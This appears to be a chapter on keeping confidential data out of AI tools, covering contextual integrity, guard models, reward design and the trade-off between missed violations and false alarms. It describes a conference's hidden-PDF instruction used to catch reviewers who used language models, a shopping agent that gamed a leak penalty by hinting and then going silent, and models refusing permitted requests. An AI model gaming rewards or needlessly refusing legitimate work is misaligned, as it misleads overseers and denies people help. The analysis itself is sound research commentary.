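> For Thursday, the board will go as high as 14.2 million for the Harbour clinic, but we open at 11. Staff hear about it on 3 March. Until then it stays among the six of us.

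The memo names no person and contains no password or account number, so a tool such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter would probably mark nothing in it. A pattern for sums of money might catch it, but would also catch most of the hospital's invoices and budgets. Yet if the clinic's owners saw the memo, they would know they could hold out for another 3.2 million.

Whether the memo is forbidden depends on more than its wording. A trade secret may be a mixing temperature that would look ordinary in a textbook, and is secret only because competitors don't know this company uses it. A manuscript under review is confidential because of its source. Deal terms are confidential until they are announced, and exam questions until the exam ends. The destination matters too, as it did for the nurse's discharge letter.

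### Five parts of an information flow

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that can describe such cases. People share information in settings such as a clinic or a classroom, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows those norms. In the now-standard version, a flow has five parts: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender passes the information on, such as "in confidence" or "with the patient's consent").

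Nissenbaum's theory is about personal privacy, and the price of a clinic isn't personal. But the five parts still fit if the subject can be an organisation:

| Part | In the memo | Where a check could learn it | A change that could make the paste acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The hospital and the clinic | The text | Both are invented, for a training exercise |
| Sender | The secretary | The login system | The board has cleared this person to use the tool |
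| Recipient | The general assistant and the company that hosts it | The deployment | An assistant on the finance department's own server |
| Type of information | Price limits in a negotiation | The text | Only the time and place of the meeting |
| Transmission principle | In confidence among six people until 3 March | Usually nowhere in the text | The hospital has announced the purchase |

The last row is often decisive, and it is the hardest to fill in. This memo happens to state its own condition, but the condition would be missing if the secretary pasted only the sentence with the prices.

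The decision table in an earlier section includes most of the elements of contextual integrity. Its data class corresponds to the type of information, its destination to the recipient, and its user role to the sender, while its purposes and exceptions cover part of the transmission principle. Contextual integrity shows which facts a rule must include before a person or software can apply it, but it doesn't determine whether the six people in the hospital example may use an AI tool.

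### Nine policies and 225 requests

A language model given a rule about "price limits in a negotiation" can recognise them in words nobody listed beforehand. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested how well open models make such judgements. He works at VMware Research, part of a software company, and wrote nine prohibitions suited to that kind of company. They cover internal data (including trade secrets, financial data and customer data), malicious instructions, attempts to expose the system's safeguards, and access to protected destinations.

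Cisneros-Velarde collected 25 requests for each policy, some permitted and some violating. Each violating request breaks exactly one policy, and many permitted ones are deliberately close to a violation. For example, one policy forbids users from asking for session cookies or temporary session files, and a permitted request asks for a place to keep the user's own working files for two days. Some violating requests mention the user's important position in the company. He left out any policy that keyword matching could mostly enforce.

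He compared 13 methods of four kinds:

- **Single prompt.** The model receives all nine policies with the request and lists the ones it breaks.
- **Per policy.** The model answers nine separate questions, one for each policy.
- **Two arguments.** For each policy, the model writes a short argument that the request complies and another that it doesn't, and then decides with both in view.
- **Convincing decision.** The model also judges whether each argument is convincing. If only one is, that argument settles the answer. Otherwise the model falls back on one of the two previous methods.

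Cisneros-Velarde made four versions of each of the last three kinds by applying two changes separately, together or not at all. One change rephrases the policy to ask whether the request is associated with the forbidden action. The other replaces the request with a step-by-step plan for carrying it out.

His accuracy score gives credit for passing a permitted request and for naming exactly the policy that a violating request breaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with the single prompt scored highest, at 55.11%. Software that passed every request would score about 53%, because that share of the requests was permitted (52.89% in the paper's description and 53.33% in its results, a difference of one request).

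The table converts some of his percentages into requests. "Both changes" means that he rephrased the policy and used a plan.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Violating requests flagged, of 105 | Flagged under the right policy | Permitted requests flagged, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, single prompt | 55.1% | 97 | 59 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, per policy, both changes | 50.2% | 73 | 30 | 37 |
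| Llama 3.1 8B, per policy, both changes | 53.3% | 32 | 23 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two arguments, both changes | 52.4% | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, two arguments, both changes | 53.3% | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Passing everything | 53.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column depends on what the paper's FN\* column means. Cisneros-Velarde writes that a high FN lets violating requests reach the AI system, which suggests that FN\* counts violating requests flagged under the wrong policy. The rows used here add up on that reading, but some others don't. In one, false positives are 100% of all requests, although only 53% of requests were permitted. Recall calculated from those inconsistent rows would be unreliable.

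Gemma 3 1B shared the second-best accuracy by flagging only 8 of the 225 requests. It missed 99 of the 105 violations, so a hospital using it would have almost no check. Llama 3.3 70B scored three points below the smaller Llama model but flagged more than twice as many violations. These counts don't support Cisneros-Velarde's argument for using small models, which he bases on the smaller model having the higher best score in both the Llama and Gemma families.

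gpt-oss-120B let through only 8 violating requests, so it would be fairly safe as a filter, but it also stopped 55 of the 120 permitted ones. That is far too many if the assistant refuses every flagged request, but might be tolerable if the assistant asks the user a question instead. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer near-violations, so it would probably cause fewer false alarms. The model also named the wrong policy, or several policies, for 38 of the violations it flagged, and a user who gets the wrong reason can't easily fix the request.

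Asking about each policy separately cut gpt-oss-120B's accuracy to 27.56%. Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models did worse, flagging every request and never singling out the right policy. One likely reason is that a model asked nine questions has nine chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly answers yes one time in ten, and the errors are independent, a permitted request gets through only 39% of the time. With twenty policies, that falls to 12%.

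Cisneros-Velarde tested no frontier models because he wanted a check that a company could run on its own hardware before sending anything to an outside provider. The six models he chose are also old now, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. They are better evidence that a check that does nothing can look effective when judged by a single accuracy figure.

### When the deciding fact is somewhere else

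A careful person with the nine policies could probably have labelled most of those requests correctly, but couldn't do the same for every confidential document. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a planning document with guidance on pay. HR put it there temporarily, and only HR and managers may see it. The user doesn't know this, and neither the file's name nor its location shows it.

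Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, call this a policy-invisible violation. The user asks for an action that fits the conversation but breaks a policy, and the model doesn't receive the facts that would reveal the breach. They tested what an assistant sends out, not what a user puts in, but a check on the hospital's memo would lack the same sort of facts.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks that lead to a violation and 60 similar ones that don't, and ran five models on them: GPT-5.4, two smaller GPT-5 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then read the records of all 600 runs. With a plain prompt, the models committed a violation in 286 of the 300 runs of risky tasks, or 95%. The prompt probably contributed, because it included instructions to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions.

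In a second condition, the system prompt also contained the company's general rules, but not which files or contacts they applied to. Violations fell to 122 of 300, or 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committed 15 in 60 runs, and GPT-5.4 nano committed 51. The rules presumably helped, even without those details, because the models treated anything that sounded like pay or strategy more cautiously. That caution could also make them refuse harmless tasks, but Wu and Gong's figures don't show whether it did, because they counted violations on the safe tasks and not needless refusals.

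Wu and Gong also ran a content-only check on the records from the plain prompt, searching for sums of money, small percentages, and words such as "salary", "margin" and "breach". Of its flags, 96% were correct, but it caught only 40% of the violations. They say the check doesn't represent commercial DLP products, which can use more than the text. But even a perfect check of the text would miss a violation that depends on whether an outside lawyer's contract has expired.

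The last arrangement supplied the missing facts. Wu and Gong built a record of the invented company, with 30 contacts, 40 documents, and the projects and groups they belonged to. It listed who could receive each document and whether each contact was still active. Their software, Sentinel, checks an action against this record in five steps:

1. It translates the action into proposed changes, such as "information flows from this document to this person".
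2. It makes a temporary copy of the record.
3. It applies the changes to the copy.
4. It tests the result against seven rules. One requires every recipient to be active, for example, and another compares each document's permitted reach with the recipient's position.
5. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

Sentinel also tracks what the assistant has opened. In one example, a user has the assistant read an overview written for partners and then a confidential quarterly report, and asks it to email a summary of both to an outside partner. Reading either document is harmless, but Sentinel blocks the email because it would send information from the confidential report outside the company.

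On the same records, Sentinel caught 267 of 304 violations (88%) and raised five false alarms. In ten of the 37 misses, it asked for clarification. Wu and Gong counted these as failures because asking doesn't by itself stop the action, but they are closer to successes for an assistant that can ask its user a question.

The 88% was measured under favourable conditions, because the same researchers wrote the tasks, the rules and a complete record. In a separate analysis, they deleted entries from the record to test the effect of gaps. Recall was 100% with the complete record, but averaged 87% when they deleted a random tenth of the entries and 52% when they deleted half. False alarms stayed at zero throughout, so an administrator who watched only for complaints about them would never notice the gaps. Deleting only the best-connected outside contact lowered recall by 23 percentage points.

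Wu and Gong also removed one kind of label at a time. Recall fell to 40% without the labels for how far information may travel, but only to 90% without those for a document's audience. This is partly because most of the rules they wrote compare a document's reach with a recipient's. The result still suggests that "may not leave the finance team" is a more useful label than "highly confidential", which leaves out who may have the document.

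All this works best when the assistant opens a file that the record lists, but the secretary pasted text. To catch confidential facts that a user types into the conversation, Sentinel compares the sums of money and percentages in an outgoing email with those in known confidential documents. A similar check on the hospital's inputs could recognise "14.2 million" if the original memo were on file, but it would miss "a bit over fourteen". Wu and Gong suggest comparing meanings instead of exact figures, but they didn't build that.

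### Definitions that depend on the subject

The hospital can also give the model a better description of what to look for, without keeping a record of the text. *ASIRF* (Priyadarshini and Ghanem, 2026) describes a redaction system that first decides which field a text belongs to, such as finance or healthcare, then looks up that field's definitions of sensitive information in a database and marks the matching passages. Adding a new kind of sensitive information requires a new database entry but no training. The hospital could add "the name of any organisation we are negotiating to buy, and any price we are considering".

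Priyadarshini and Ghanem ran the system on ten small open models and compared it with Privacy Filter. Two of their eight test sets come from invented worlds, with data types such as "Temporal Clearance Level" that no detector could have learned in training. The table shows results for Ministral 14B, one of the strongest of the ten, when separate model calls handled the three steps.

| Test set | Privacy Filter, recall | ASIRF, recall | Privacy Filter, precision | ASIRF, precision |
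|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.270 | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Healthcare | 0.206 | 0.761 | 0.730 | 0.602 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.530 | 0.936 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Archive of Forgotten Futures (invented) | 0.217 | 0.908 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.882 |

The system found far more in the fields that Privacy Filter doesn't cover, but usually with lower precision. In finance, about half of what it marked was wrong. Priyadarshini and Ghanem consider a needless redaction a minor error, which is true when a system masks text but not when it refuses the input.

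They report that ASIRF had the higher recall in 68 of 80 combinations of model and test set. That count uses whichever of the system's two versions did better each time, but a hospital would have to choose one in advance. They also generated five of the eight test sets themselves, including the first four in the table.

Most of the advantage over Privacy Filter on the Archive set came from using a general language model rather than from the lookup. When Priyadarshini and Ghanem removed the lookup, recall fell from 0.908 to 0.698 for Ministral 14B, but only from 0.902 to 0.877 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.783 to 0.750 for Qwen3 14B. All three still far exceeded Privacy Filter's 0.217.

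ASIRF adapts to only one part of contextual integrity, the type of information. It would mask the Harbour clinic's price on 2 March and again on 4 March, even though the whole staff knew about the purchase by then.

### Marks on manuscripts

An institution can avoid repeating some of these judgements by having a person make them once and mark the material. The most common marks are sensitivity labels, which Microsoft Purview's label control relies on. But a label is attached to the file, so someone who copies a few sentences out of the file usually leaves the label behind.

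In peer review, a mark on a manuscript might have to express several conditions. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had two rules for reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish the review. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors could insist on Policy A or also accept Policy B, and that the organisers matched papers with compatible reviewers. It also lists acceptable kinds of service, including institutional subscriptions, consumer accounts whose owners have opted out of training, and models that people host themselves, though it describes this as an oversimplification. Whether a reviewer may paste in a manuscript therefore depends on the authors' choice, the reviewer's assignment and possibly the account, none of which normally appears in the manuscript.

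The organisers set a trap instead of relying on assistants to work it out, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. For each paper, software picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF that a person wouldn't see but that would tell a language model to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer under Policy A uploaded the PDF and copied out the answer, the organisers could tell from the phrases.

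The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers removed those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers because the person required to review on each paper's behalf was among those caught.

Wrong flags matter a great deal because the penalty is so heavy. The chance of any particular pair of phrases is below one in ten billion, and Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001. They calculated this figure rather than counting reviewers who later proved their innocence. A person also checked every flagged review, to exclude any that merely mentioned the hidden text. False alarms were therefore probably very rare, and much rarer than anyone could guarantee with a detector in this field.

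Recall is unknown and probably much lower. News of the trap was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the answer. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The 795 reviews are therefore best treated as a minimum.

The method has two drawbacks for other institutions that might copy it. It reveals a forbidden input only after the reviewer has submitted the review, long after the AI company received the manuscript. It also works only if the model follows instructions inside a document, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all say their models shouldn't do by default. As models get better at ignoring such instructions, the method will catch fewer people.

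An open notice would fit the principle better. A conference could print "under confidential review, check your reviewing policy before using AI" on every page. An assistant that treats the notice as information could then mention it to the reviewer before writing anything, as with the supplier's price list in an earlier section. This would also help reviewers who had forgotten which policy they were under.

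### Blocking by the clock

Exam questions are easier to judge because their status changes at a known time. China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, takes place in June and has 12.9 million registrations this year, according to 申's *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (2026). During the exam, Chinese AI companies switch off the features most useful for cheating. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026), citing Chinese state television, reports that the companies planned to block photo recognition and explanations only during exam hours and to keep answering everyday questions. Homework apps for schoolchildren were also to restrict their answers.

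The year before, the companies had restricted photo recognition to different degrees. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photos but wouldn't answer questions about a test paper. According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), Doubao could still identify a landscape, but Kimi rejected every image.

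Even the narrower kind of block doesn't distinguish a live exam from other test papers. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026) reports that on the morning of 7 June 2026, two journalists outside an exam centre in Shenzhen sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper, which it refused on both their phones. One phone displayed a message that the feature was closed during the exam to keep it fair. The other displayed only a message that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same screenshot. A mock paper is a permitted input, so all of these refusals were false alarms.

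Press reports mention other people the blocks caught by mistake but don't give a number. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025), citing the Guardian, describes university students who couldn't use the tools for their coursework. One complained of having to download ChatGPT again because DeepSeek wouldn't accept pictures. The share of false alarms must be very high. Candidates may not take phones into the exam room, so nearly everyone who photographs a test paper during those hours is presumably doing something other than cheating on the gaokao.

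The companies may still be right to impose the block. It lasts a few hours at a time, an honest user can usually wait until the afternoon, and a leaked answer could be unfair to millions of candidates. The argument is much weaker for a university whose exams run for five weeks, because other students need help with the same subjects during that time.

A university that runs its own assistant could be more precise. It could load each live exam's questions into a filter, flag any message that closely matches one, and delete the questions when the exam ends. Until 3 March, the hospital could similarly protect its memo with a filter that blocks any message mentioning the Harbour clinic. Like Purview's rule for a merger's code name, this filter would miss a paraphrase. It would also stop a nurse from writing to the clinic about a patient's appointment. And unless the hospital stores the name in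 scrambled form, everyone who can read the filter's settings will learn which clinic it plans to buy.

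## Training a model to raise the objection

A provider can train its models to object, and so can a hospital or vendor that runs an open model. Prompting alone often makes a model too permissive or too restrictive. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which models with privacy instructions tended to share "everything or nothing" instead of judging each case.

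No published study appears to train an assistant to object when users enter data they are not allowed to share. In the closest work, *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the US bank Capital One to check users' messages against written rules, but most of the rules concern harmful content such as hacking or hate speech. Other researchers have trained models to obey a deployer over a user, or to leave private details out of the emails they write. Their results support individual steps of the procedure below, but nobody has published a test of the whole procedure on forbidden inputs.

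### From a rule to a trained model

Suppose the hospital's software vendor wants an open model to follow rules like the hospital's. It could proceed in six steps:

1. **Specify the behaviour.** The vendor writes down when the model should process an input, flag it, ask a question or refuse. It also defines a good refusal, as the hospital's system prompt does.
2. **Generate matched examples.** A language model writes many different rules and messages. Each message appears under one rule that forbids it and another that permits it, and each rule also gets a harmless message that closely resembles a forbidden one. Because the patients are invented, the vendor doesn't have to collect real forbidden inputs.
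3. **Write the target replies.** A strong model drafts them and people check a sample. For a permitted input, the target is the finished task without a warning, since a model trained on needless warnings will produce them.
4. **Fine-tune.** The vendor trains the model to reproduce the target replies.
5. **Apply reinforcement learning.** The model writes several replies to each example, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.
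6. **Test on unseen policies.** The vendor sets aside whole rules before training. If it sets aside only messages, the model can pass by remembering what each rule forbids.

### Two messages under two rules

The invented hospital from earlier sections has a general assistant, which may not process patient information, and a referral tool, which may be used only to draft referrals for real patients. A doctor sends the same two messages to both. Message A is "Draft a referral to the blood clinic for Fenna Jorritsma, born 14 March 1951, who has a clotting disorder." Message B is the same but adds "She is an invented patient for Tuesday's class."

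| Rule in the system prompt | Message | Desired reply |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant: no identifiable patients, invented ones allowed | A | "Rule 4 of the hospital's AI policy doesn't allow patient information here. I can draft a referral with blanks for you to fill in." |
| Referral tool: referrals for real patients only | A | The finished referral, with no warning |
| General assistant | B | The finished referral, with no warning |
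| Referral tool | B | "This tool only drafts referrals for real patients. You can use the general assistant for teaching material." |

A model that refuses every request about a real patient and helps with every request about an invented one gets two of the four cases right. A model that always refuses in the general assistant and never in the referral tool also gets two right, as does one that refuses everything. To get all four right, the model has to use both the rule and the message.

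According to *SingGuard* (2026), models that check content often learn to map surface patterns to fixed labels, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change their verdict. SingGuard's training data therefore presents the same content under different policies, with the label determined separately for each policy.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of pair for a model that shares its name with Capital One's but is separate from it. In some pairs, they keep the record of what an AI agent did and change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. In others, they keep the policy and change a fact in the record, such as whether someone had authorised the action. They also reorder and rename the rules so that the model can't learn that "rule 4" always means patient data.

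The harmless message has to closely resemble the prohibited one. In one example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a rule forbids generating personal identification numbers, and the model should refuse a request for a sample passport number but answer a request to explain what PII is. A model could tell these requests apart without learning where the rule's boundary lies. The clue that a message is harmless also has to vary. If every harmless example contains the word "invented", the model may learn to accept any message containing that word. Some harmless examples should instead have a textbook heading or an exercise number, and some prohibited ones should claim that a patient is invented while the attached file shows a real admission.

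### Why the rule belongs in the input

The vendor could instead train the hospital's rule into the model's weights, using thousands of messages labelled according to the rule but without showing the model its text. Older safety classifiers work like this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from the labelled examples, and that the developer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. A vendor serving 300 clinics might need 300 models. The vendor would also have to retrain the hospital's model on 3 March, when the contents of the memo about buying the Harbour clinic stop being secret. If the rule is part of the input, an administrator only has to edit a sentence.

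A model needs training on varied rules to apply new ones well. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand, on topics that included US health and student privacy law, and used language models to expand them into 5,000 rules and 40,000 policies. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different datasets and tested them on rules that were not in the training data. Training on ordinary safety data with fixed categories of harm raised the model's F1 from 26.7% to 33.3%, while training on the same amount of data with varied policies raised it to 75.4%.

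Fixed classifiers are still useful. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. Such a classifier is better suited to detecting passwords, which look the same in every hospital, than to applying rules about rotas or suppliers' documents.

### Guard models that take a written policy

A guard model classifies messages or replies but doesn't respond to the user. An institution can put one in front of an assistant it can't retrain.

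OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes, takes a policy and some content from the developer and returns its reasoning and a verdict. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of test inputs correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 32.5% for the model it was based on. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right for about 46% of inputs. OpenAI warns that the method is slow and costly, and runs small, fast classifiers first to choose which content needs it.

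DynaGuard is smaller and judges the assistant's replies rather than the user's input. Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,000 examples, half of which used their varied policies, and then applied reinforcement learning with 11,000 more. The 8-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 73.1% on their handcrafted test, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

Capital One's AdaGuard checks a user's message against a list of policies and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each one. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built its training data from public safety datasets. For each category in those datasets, a language model wrote several policies, some with exceptions. The model's instructions included a sample policy that forbids requests for practical guidance on illegal acts but permits questions about the law. The researchers matched each message with several policies, had one model write the reasoning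 and verdicts, and had another check them. They also had three models judge every message-policy pair 32 times each, and counted a pair as hard if any model gave its most common verdict less than 85% of the time.

This produced 13,008 messages for fine-tuning, with about five policies each, and 3,500 for reinforcement learning, with about six each. About a third of the pairs in the reinforcement learning set were hard, twice the share in the fine-tuning set.

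AdaGuard can reason about every policy, about none, or only about those it predicts to be hard. To train the last mode, the researchers compare each verdict the model reaches by reasoning with its verdict on the same pair without reasoning. The reward is 1.5 if reasoning corrected a mistake, −1.25 if it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and −0.75 if both verdicts were wrong. If both were right, the reward is 1 for a hard pair and 0.8 for an easy one, which discourages needless reasoning. When the researchers removed this comparison, the model reasoned about nearly every policy instead of roughly a third, with the same accuracy.

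The table shows results on 12,291 test messages whose policies come from categories the researchers kept out of training. A message counts as a violation if it breaks any of its policies. The times are averages over all the tests in the paper.

| Model | F1 on unseen policies | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard policies | 88.2% | 7.5 |
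| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2% | 11.6 |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 79.6% | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 88.8% | 3.9 |

AdaGuard is built on a small version of Gemma 4 and nearly matches a much larger version that wasn't trained as a guard. The larger model was also faster than AdaGuard with reasoning, so a hospital with enough memory to run it would gain little from AdaGuard. AdaGuard is more useful where memory is scarce.

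The average combines very different results. Scored policy by policy, AdaGuard had an F1 of 90.0% on easy pairs and 63.5% on hard ones, and a confidential memo without names or numbers would probably be a hard case. The held-out categories include privacy violations, but in safety datasets that label usually covers requests to expose or track someone, and a nurse who asks for a plain-language discharge letter has no such aim. The researchers also generated the test policies with the same kind of process as the training policies, and they say the next step is to test on policies from real deployments.

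Reinforcement learning helped some models much more than others. It raised AdaGuard's F1 by policy from 76.5% to 80.1%, and a weaker model's from 46.3% to 64.5%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it raised the largest model's accuracy by about one percentage point and lowered the middle one's by 0.6 points. Hoover and colleagues got 75.9% on unfamiliar policies from fine-tuning on labels alone and 75.4% after adding written reasoning and reinforcement learning, although the combined method did much better on ordinary safety tests. The vendor should therefore measure the fine-tuned model before paying for reinforcement learning.

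### Training a model to put the deployer first

A guard model only judges whether an input is permitted. An assistant that does the refusing itself must also follow the hospital's rule over the nurse's request. Researchers train assistants to do this with examples where instructions conflict and the target reply follows the one with higher priority.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard similar training, using conflicts between system, developer and user messages. The larger model scored 99.3% on keeping its system prompt secret, compared with 83.2% for the original gpt-oss model. But when a developer told it not to output a certain phrase and a user tried to trick it into doing so, it resisted 78.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the original. OpenAI doesn't know why it did worse, but training it to classify content may have weakened its ability to follow rules in conversation. A vendor that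 trains an assistant for both tasks should therefore test both.

### Training on appropriate information flows

Researchers have also trained models to follow contextual integrity, the theory of information flows from the previous section. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan et al. (2025) trained models to write messages that include what a task needs and leave out what the recipient shouldn't learn. A message booking an event, for example, might include a name, a date and the number of guests, but not the user's finances or medical history.

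*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, gives the details. GPT-4 generated the data, with 590 examples for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for testing. The model first reasons about each item and then writes its reply. If the reply has the right format, its reward is

reward = share of required items included − share of restricted items included.

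A reply scores 0 if it reveals everything (1 − 1) or nothing (0 − 0), so the model can earn a positive reward only by being selective about what it reveals.

The share of test replies that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B and from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test set is small, so differences of a few points mean little. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports results on PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark for AI assistants that take actions. Mistral-7B leaked private information in 47.9% of cases before training and 31.1% afterwards, while its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.84 out of 3. A prompt with only an instruction to reason about privacy reduced leaks to 28.8% but cut helpfulness to 1.17, because the model withheld information that the task needed. Leaks also fell for both Qwen models but not for Llama-3.1-8B,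 which had leaked least to begin with.

The reward finds restricted items by matching keywords, so it would overlook a paraphrase. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) describes this problem in a shopping agent that was penalised for mentioning private facts. Within 16 training steps the agent almost stopped naming them, but an observer could still infer them from vaguer wording, such as a remark that the customer "is going through a personal transition". The leak ended only after step 21, when the agent stopped answering the store's assistant altogether.

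Their alternative uses pairs of tasks that differ only in the private facts, and penalises the agent when a second model can tell from its behaviour which version it has. On tasks that required talking to the store's assistant, an observer could initially identify the right version about 90% of the time. After training, this fell to about 52%, close to guessing, and task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. *PrivAct* (2026) also uses rewards that depend on leaks, in multi-agent systems, and reports a better balance between privacy and helpfulness.

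These methods train an assistant to judge what to disclose to other people. The hospital's rule limits what staff disclose to the assistant, so the model would have to apply the same judgement to what staff tell it.

### A reward with two penalties

The shopping agent's silence shows what can happen when a reward penalises only one kind of mistake. A simple reward for the hospital's assistant would penalise both:

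reward = −20 for processing a forbidden input, −10 for refusing a permitted one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the vendor has 1,000 invented training messages, of which 100 are forbidden, 300 are permitted but look sensitive, and 600 contain nothing sensitive. The table compares three ways the model could behave, using the costs from the earlier example.

| Behaviour | Misses | False alarms | Total reward, misses penalised | Total reward, both penalised |
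|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes everything | 100 | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Refuses everything that looks sensitive | 0 | 300 | 0 | −3,000 |
| Applies the rule, with some mistakes | 10 | 15 | −200 | −350 |

If the reward penalises only misses, the best behaviour is to refuse everything that looks sensitive. Adding the second penalty, for refusing permitted messages, makes this the worst of the three behaviours, worse even than having no check. For a single message that has probability *p* of being forbidden, refusing has the higher expected reward when 20*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds one third. Without the second penalty, refusing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

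The vendor made the examples, so it already knows which inputs are forbidden. The grader only has to determine what the reply did, which is easier than judging the input again. The vendor can also reward clear and polite replies, as long as style can't make up for a wrong decision. Kazemi Rad and colleagues apply this safeguard to reasoning, where a grade for quality can increase the reward for a correct verdict but never reduces the penalty for a wrong one.

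Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. In standard GRPO, the trainer compares each reply only with the model's other replies to the same example. If fine-tuning has already made the model refuse everything sensitive, it will refuse message B in the general assistant every time, and because all those refusals get the same score, it will learn nothing from them. The fine-tuning data therefore needs plenty of permitted inputs with complete answers. He and colleagues put the replies to both halves of a pair in one group. The vendor could do the same, so that needless refusals of message B would score below correct refusals of message A even if the model always refused both.

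### Over-refusal and the choice of harmless examples

Harmless training examples help much more if they share features with the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines models that learn to refuse harmful requests and also refuse harmless ones with similar features. Mixing in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, left this over-refusal strong. The researchers extracted the features that triggered refusals from the harmful examples and generated harmless requests with the same features. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal an attack but are everyday words in database work. With far fewer of these matched examples, the models refused harmless requests much less often and still became safer against harmful ones. For the hospital, the equivalent triggers are names, birth dates and diagnoses, so recipes and travel plans would be poor choices for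 the harmless half of the data.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, which leaves a model with similar internal responses to toxic requests and to those that only seem toxic. Training the model to refuse the first kind therefore makes it more likely to refuse the second. The paper proposes a contrastive stage that trains the model to separate the two. This stage reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability.

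Both papers concern harmful requests. For written rules, the best evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained models on 10,939 examples that included matched pairs. On their own test of 500 violations and 500 permitted cases, their largest model missed 89 violations and wrongly flagged 16 permitted cases. GPT-5.2, which had no such training, missed only 31 violations but wrongly flagged 208 permitted cases.

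Feng and colleagues' model lost its advantage over GPT-5.2 on rules written by another team. On DynaGuard's test, both models caught the same number of violations, but Feng and colleagues' model wrongly flagged 59 of the 276 permitted cases, while GPT-5.2 flagged 25. Their smallest model fell from 82.6% accuracy on their own test to 51.4% on DynaGuard's, barely better than guessing. DynaGuard's model also did worse on the other team's test, scoring 80.1% on its own and 64.1% on theirs. Matched pairs can teach a model the kinds of rules and exceptions that one team wrote. The vendor should therefore collect rules from several hospitals, leave one hospital out of training, and judge the model by how it handles that hospital's rules.

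## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Most detectors and guard models give each message a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the check acts. A lower threshold catches more forbidden inputs but raises more false alarms. Permitted messages usually far outnumber forbidden ones, so a small change in the false-positive rate can determine whether most flags are correct.

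Suppose the hospital's staff send 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 are forbidden. A check with 90% recall catches 180 of them and misses 20. The number of false alarms among the other 9,800 depends on the false-positive rate. The last column is based on an administrator spending two minutes on each flag.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | All flags | Precision | Time to review the flags |
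|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 670 | 27% | 22 hours |
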